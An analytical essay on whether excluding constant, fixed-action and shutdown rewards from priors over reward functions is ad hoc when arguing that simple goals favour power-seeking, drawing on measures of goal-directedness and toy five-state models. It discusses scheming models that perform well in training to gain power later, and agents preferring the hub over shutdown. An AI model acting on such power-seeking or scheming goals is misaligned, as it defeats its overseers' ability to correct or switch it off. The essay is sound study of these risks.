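Philosophers of science call a change to a theory ad hoc if it does nothing except rescue the theory from a counterexample. Karl Popper accepted a rescue only if it made the theory easier to test. For example, astronomers in the 1840s proposed that an unseen planet caused the irregular orbit of Uranus. They could calculate where to look for it, and they found Neptune in 1846. Changing "all swans are white" to "all swans are white, except the black ones" only makes the claim harder to refute. Imre Lakatos wanted a change to predict something new and to fit the ideas behind its research programme. Samuel Schindler has argued that a hypothesis is ad hoc if neither the theory it protects nor our background knowledge gives a reason to believe it.

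These philosophers had scientific hypotheses in mind, whereas a rule that leaves out certain rewards narrows the scope of a claim. The same suspicion applies, because anyone can make "most simple goals favour power-seeking" true by leaving out enough of the goals that don't. Four questions help to tell a principled rule from an ad hoc one:

- Can one state the rule without mentioning power-seeking?
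- Would there be a reason for the rule if nobody were interested in power-seeking?
- Does the rule treat like cases alike, dropping every reward to which its reason applies, including those that favour the conclusion?
- Does the rule give the same answer when someone describes the same situation differently, for example by renaming the states or adding the same amount to every reward?

If a rule fails any of the four tests, a result that depends on it gives the claim little support. A rule that passes all four can still be a poor guide to the goals of real systems.

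### No preferences, no agent

Tarsney excludes constant rewards because a system that values all outcomes equally has no final goals and so is not a genuine agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) supports a similar view when it discusses how to build AI systems that are not agents. It describes goal-directedness as including a capacity for preferences about the environment. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a language model trained only to model human text is not. Having a goal also requires an arbitrary choice of what to value, and a constant reward involves no such choice. Neither account relies on the concept of power, so this reason for excluding constants is independent of the conclusion.

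The rule also has no borderline cases. As long as the process never ends, a reward of 1 in A and 0.999 everywhere else represents the same preferences as a reward of 1 in A and 0 everywhere else, so preferences do not gradually weaken to none as the difference between the rewards shrinks.

A rule that drops constant programs would drop "always give 1", even though that reward gives the agent a reason to keep running if rewards stop in Off. It would also keep the reward for S, which differs between states but gives no reason to prefer any action in the five-state example. A better rule would drop a reward if every policy has the same expected return under it. This goes slightly beyond Tarsney's reason, since an agent that values having been at S does have a preference but can't act on it.

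Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, raise a difficulty for any appeal to what counts as an agent. We can describe any system that produces outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. Calling such goals meaningless requires a further principle, and Abel et al. argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

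The difficulty is serious for someone trying to tell whether a system has a goal, but less so for a prior over reward functions, which starts from the goal. Anyone who knows the environment can work out whether a given reward is trivial without interpreting any behaviour, so Tarsney's reason for dropping constant rewards holds despite this objection.

The broken thermostat is more relevant to fixed-action rewards, since an agent that always takes x behaves just like it. Abel and colleagues use a definition of agency based on work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. It requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. An agent that takes x whatever it observes seems to fail the last condition, which might be a reason to exclude fixed-action rewards too.

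But this conclusion depends on the environment. If rewards stop in Off, a patient agent rewarded for x chooses y at S so that it can take x many times later, which looks like adaptation. A system with the same reward function would then be an agent in one environment and a mere mechanism in another. Abel and colleagues add that whether any policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one counts.

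Tarsney's reason for exclusion doesn't apply to shutdown rewards, because an agent that wants to be off prefers Off to every other state. Excluding them would also violate his condition of symmetry between outcomes.

Even excluding only constant rewards turns a figure for all systems into a figure for agents. To predict what a new system will do, one then has to multiply that figure by the chance that the system is an agent.

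### Measures of goal-directedness

A numerical measure could replace the debate over what counts as an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose one called maximum entropy goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It compares two predictions of a system's choices. The first assumes that the system pursues a given utility function with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible, and the second assumes that it chooses completely at random. The score is how much higher the average log probability of the system's choices is under the first prediction than under the second, using the degree of competence that predicts best.

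In one example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. A model that predicts these frequencies has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit. The score measures evidence for a goal, much as bits measure how far each choice shifts an observer's odds.

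MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for goal-directedness with respect to any utility function it cannot affect. Every policy therefore scores zero with respect to a constant utility function. An agent with constant utility is modeled as acting uniformly at random, which predicts behavior no better than guessing. This is a second reason to exclude constants, and it does not depend on power.

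The measure gives quite different results for the other degenerate rewards. The table lists an optimal agent's score in the five-state example over ten choices, without discounting and with actions in Off still counted.

| Reward | Score of an optimal agent, in bits |
|---|---|
| zero, or being in S | 0 |
| being in Off, or being in H | 1 |
| being in A, or being in B | 2 |
| taking x, or taking y | 10 |

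The rewards for repeating one action rank highest because they predict every choice, while the others predict only the choices that affect where the agent goes. MacDermott and colleagues note that with a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness with respect to variables that exclude the actions, such as the states. This excludes fixed-action rewards only because the class of utility functions no longer contains them, and it contains them again if the last action becomes part of the state.

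They also mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. That would deal with contrived functions made to fit one policy, but it would not exclude a fixed-action reward, which is one of the simplest there is.

A shutdown reward has a positive score, so a rule that drops only zero-score rewards keeps it. A stricter rule that required more than one bit would drop the reward for Off and keep those for A and B. Which rewards the stricter rule drops depends on how many choices lie between the agent and its goal, though the rule might look principled because it mentions neither power nor shutdown. If Off and A changed places, the reward for Off would score two bits and the reward for A one.

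There is no natural threshold above zero either. MacDermott and colleagues took a small grid with a cliff along one edge and enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The score of an optimal policy with respect to the true reward fell, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. A constant reward is the limiting case in which every square is a goal.

The measure is also unsigned, so the worst possible policy for a utility function can score as high as the best. In the five-state example, going to the hub scores one bit with respect to the shutdown reward. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such policies negative scores.

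In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it with occasional mistakes. They tested the method on an object moving through a grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. An object that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device, with odds of more than 100 million to one. An object that turned whenever it met a wall was also almost certainly a device, while one that went straight to a balloon counted as an agent. They describe the thermostat as a borderline case because its device description ("if it is too cold, start heating") and its agent description ("keep the temperature near the setting") are about equally short.

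The comparison did not include a fixed-action reward, but it suggests how one would fare. If action x is rewarded in every state, "always take x" fully describes the behaviour, so adding a goal and a planner explains nothing more. If rewards stop in Off, the agent may have to find its way around the off switch, and the goal becomes the shorter description. With a shutdown reward in a large maze, the behaviour is also better described as an agent pursuing a goal, for the same reason as with a reward for reaching any other room.

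The list of possible goals also affects the result. An object that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92% probability of being a device, but the list did not include the zero reward. If the zero reward had been a fifth goal with equal weight, and the object had followed it by choosing among the four actions at random, the probability of an agent would have been about 80%. The choice of goals therefore determines whether this method classifies a system without preferences as an agent.

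Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score a policy by how much more likely it is to arise from optimising a random reward function than from choosing actions at random. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of policy in 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed put in some state. Policies with high scores stayed put less often and reached more states, which Xu and Rivera take as a sign that the measure captures something related to power-seeking.

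That relation is a defect when the score is used to exclude rewards. Suppose each state in the five-state example has an independent random reward and the agent maximises its average return. Optimal agents go to the hub two thirds of the time, while random policies go there half the time, so going to the hub scores 4/3 and shutting down scores 2/3. A rule that required a score of at least 1 would drop the shutdown reward, but only because most random rewards favour the hub. Reporting that the remaining rewards favour the hub would then be circular, because the rule already builds in that conclusion.

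### Shah's argument from explicit utility functions

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function will usually show goal-driven behaviour. He reasons that such a function has to be fairly simple and that "simple utility functions seem particularly likely to lead to goal-directed behavior". If this is right, a simplicity prior favours goal-directed agents even without excluding degenerate rewards.

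The suggestion is plausible when the comparison is with very complicated utility functions. Any behaviour, however erratic, is optimal under some reward function, and most such functions are long lists of arbitrary preferences over what the agent does at each moment. By contrast, a short function such as "be in A" makes an agent head for A from many different starting points.

The comparison fails for the shortest reward functions. In the zero-first language, 55% of the weight goes to rewards under which all policies tie and 25% to fixed-action rewards. The remaining 20% goes to rewards that give the agent a reason to reach a particular state, including 5% for the shutdown reward. Shah's suggestion therefore holds for functions that are short but not the very shortest, and simplicity alone gives no reason to exclude the shortest.

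One could save the suggestion that simple reward functions lead to goal-directed behaviour by excluding those that don't, but it would then be true by definition. A better defence is that people or training processes give agents utility functions for a reason, and hardly anyone would write a constant as an agent's whole goal. This is plausible, but it depends on which functions get selected rather than how simple they are, so it would apply equally to a long function that nobody wanted. It is also a weak reason to exclude the shutdown reward, which some people have proposed using on purpose.

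### Filters made for testing intelligence

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had good reason to exclude constant environments from an intelligence test because, like an exam question that every candidate gets right, they don't distinguish between test-takers. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports a recurring complaint that test designers use a simplicity prior over environments when they need a measure of difficulty.

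*Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis on early prototypes, describes the aim of the planned test as placing people, animals and machines on a single scale. The thesis compares people with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, on the same kind of test. A task on which every participant gets the same score adds nothing to such a comparison.

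Excluding constant rewards from a test does not show that systems rarely have them, so it does not by itself justify excluding them from a forecast about systems' goals.

The full condition also removes too much, since it drops the reward for A along with the shutdown reward. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) explains that an agent may be stuck in a "hole" for a while, as long as it can get out or find different rewards inside. Neither Off nor A offers a way out or different rewards.

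A weaker condition would require only that the agent's choices can change its total return from the start. In the five-state example, this excludes only the zero reward, other constants that continue in Off, and the reward for S. But this condition is the same as dropping rewards that give every policy the same return, so appealing to the purpose of testing intelligence adds nothing to Tarsney's reason.

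Other ideas about intelligence would be circular as filters. The post *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are means that help with most ends. By this definition, an agent that went straight to its off switch could count as unintelligent even if being off was all it wanted. If we kept only the intelligent agents, we would find that they gathered resources and options because we had selected them for doing so.

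### Selecting for competence

People discard systems that do nothing useful, so a forecast should concern the goals of systems that have passed some test of competence. This is the most practical reason for exclusion, and it can be stated without referring to power-seeking. However, much of its effect can look like an effect of simplicity.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines an argument of this kind about schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Many different goals could lead a model to scheme, so training that favours simplicity could select the simplest of them. A model that pursues what its trainers specified must have that one goal, which may be more complex.

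This comparison covers only models that already get the maximum reward in training, so simplicity matters only among the goals left after that selection. The zero goal is simpler than any of these, but a model that had it would have no reason to perform well, so the comparison excludes it.

A calculation in the five-state example shows how much effect selection can have. Suppose trainers start an agent at H ten times, with no way to reach Off, and keep it only if it goes to A every time. Its reward comes from the zero-first language, and an indifferent agent chooses at random. In one version, x always leads to A. In the other, the trainers randomly swap the effects of x and y before each trial and show the agent which action has which effect.

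| Reward | Passes if x always leads to A | Passes if the actions are swapped at random |
|---|---|---|
| zero, or being in S, H or Off | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| taking x | always | 1 in 1,024 |
| taking y | never | 1 in 1,024 |
| being in A | always | always |
| being in B | never | never |

Suppose a surviving agent starts at S and actions count in Off. After the first kind of training, it shuts down with probability 71%, because most survivors have a reward for x. Before training, shutting down was strictly optimal with probability 17.5%. After the second kind, the agent goes to the hub with probability 99%. In both cases, the chance that its reward leaves a tie falls from 55% to about 1% or less.

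The prior affects the probability of going to the hub far less than the training does. In the state-first language, that probability is 44% after the first kind of training and more than 99% after the second. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that simple goals favour power-seeking, although the trainers had eliminated the goals that held most of the prior's weight.

Selection doesn't always eliminate shutdown rewards either. Suppose the trainers use randomly swapped actions and switch the agent off whenever it reaches A, and only then. An agent that wants to be off would go to A every time. It would pass as reliably as one that wants to be in A, and the survivors would be split about evenly between the two goals. This is how Goldstein and Robinson propose to get useful work from shutdown-seeking systems.

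The argument also concerns agents' goals, which may differ from the rewards used to train them. Li and colleagues trained competent robots on suitable recordings with zero rewards, so useful behaviour doesn't rule out a constant training reward.

One of Carlsmith's reasons to doubt that simplicity strongly influences which goals a model learns is that, if it did, training should produce the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the training was about. Carlsmith's deliberately odd example is a model that learns to collect gold coins but ends up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, because that is the simplest goal for a model that understands the world. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and notes that common stories about schemers give them goals more closely connected to their training.

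It is also unclear how strongly training favours simple goals. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, any of which could become its goal. Pointing to one of them takes no more than about 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. Under a simplicity prior, the same 50 bits would make the simplest goal about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The two figures can't both be right, and only evidence about training can show which is closer.

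The usual justification for Occam's razor is also weak here. Carlsmith points out that preferring simple hypotheses works because real patterns tend to be simple, but there is no true goal for a model to discover unless some form of moral realism is correct.

Simplicity may also be confused with what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, in which something counts as simple just because it is more probable. If everyone in a town is equally likely to be a murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". If "simple goals" means the goals that training tends to produce, a useful goal is simple by definition, regardless of its program length.

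### Dropping the shutdown reward but keeping the reward for A

None of these reasons distinguishes the reward for being in Off from the reward for being in A. The table shows how each reason applies to four kinds of reward in the five-state example.

| Rule | Constant in a never-ending process | Fixed-action reward | Reward for Off | Reward for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drop rewards that express no preferences | drop | keep | keep | keep |
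| drop rewards with a goal-directedness score of zero, counting only states | drop | not in the class | keep | keep |
| keep only reward-sensitive cases | drop | keep if actions count in Off | drop | drop |
| keep only competent agents, with varied training | drop | drop | keep if the task leads to Off | keep if the task leads to A |

Each of the two rewards is 1 in a single absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. A rule that excludes only the reward for Off must therefore rely on the state's position, its meaning, or what an optimal agent does.

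A rule based on position might exclude rewards for absorbing states that the agent can reach in one step. Swapping Off and A reverses the rule's result, and the only reason to adopt the rule is the result it gives.

A better reason for excluding shutdown rewards might be that they don't describe meaningful goals, because being switched off differs from sitting in a room. But a goal need not concern only what happens while the agent exists. People make wills and care about what happens after their deaths, so a preference about one's own absence is coherent. The objection that nobody wants an agent that switches itself off is about usefulness, and it applies just as well to an agent that goes to A and stays there forever.

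If shutdown rewards were excluded because of what they mean, the rule should also exclude every other reward that depends only on whether the agent is off. A penalty of 1 for being in Off is one such reward, and it makes going to the hub strictly optimal. If a prior gives this penalty and the reward for being in Off equal weight, excluding both removes as much weight from the hub's side as from the shutdown side, and the rule no longer guarantees the result.

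Exclusion is also difficult because different reward programs can rank policies identically. If rewards stop in Off, "always give −1" ranks all policies exactly as a shutdown reward does, though its program never mentions Off. A rule against programs that refer to shutdown would miss it. A rule based on policy rankings would catch it, but would have to specify which rankings to exclude, and the obvious choice is those under which the agent shuts itself down.

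The remaining rule excludes rewards based on what an optimal agent does, which makes it circular. In the small languages, once the ties and fixed-action rewards are gone, dropping the shutdown reward raises the hub's share from 75% to 100%, but that result follows from the exclusion itself. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't need this exclusion, because it counts shutdown rewards and shows that other members of their orbits outnumber them.

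### Reporting ties as a third category

Instead of excluding degenerate rewards, one can keep every reward and report three probabilities: that the power-seeking action is strictly optimal, that the other action is strictly optimal, and that the two tie. For the zero-first language with discounting and actions counting in Off, these are 0.275, 0.175 and 0.55. A reader who accepts Tarsney's reason for exclusion can divide each of the first two by their sum. A reader who wants a forecast for all systems, including those without goals, can use the three probabilities unchanged. Optimality probabilities are less informative because they count the same ties for both actions.

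Preferences between two outcomes also fall naturally into three categories. MacDermott and colleagues note that there are effectively only three utility functions for whether the mouse gets the cheese: one favours getting it, one favours not getting it, and one is indifferent.

One drawback of the proposal is that a tie can arise for several reasons. The agent may have no preferences, it may have preferences it can't act on, or the policies may have the same average return but different discounted returns. Anyone who reports ties should therefore also say how the agent values the future and whether rewards continue in Off. Reporting a separate figure for rewards that give every policy the same return would let readers apply Tarsney's rule on its own.

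Small changes to a reward can also break exact ties, and a reward from a neural network would almost never produce one. One remedy is to count two actions as tied if choosing the worse one lowers the return by less than, say, 5% of the difference in return between the best and worst policies. Multiplying the reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it in a task that never ends, doesn't change which actions tie.

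With γ = 0.99, choosing the wrong action at S under a fixed-action reward loses 1% of that difference, so both fixed-action rewards would count as ties. The figures for the zero-first language would become 0.15 for the hub, 0.05 for shutting down and 0.80 for ties. With γ = 0.9, the loss is 10%, and the original figures don't change. The tolerance is also a choice, but anyone can vary it and see whether the result changes, which is harder to do with a reward that is missing from the prior.

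The size of the third category is the probability that the reward function doesn't determine the agent's choice. The choice then depends on the agent's training and habits, so a large third category doesn't mean that most agents would be harmless.
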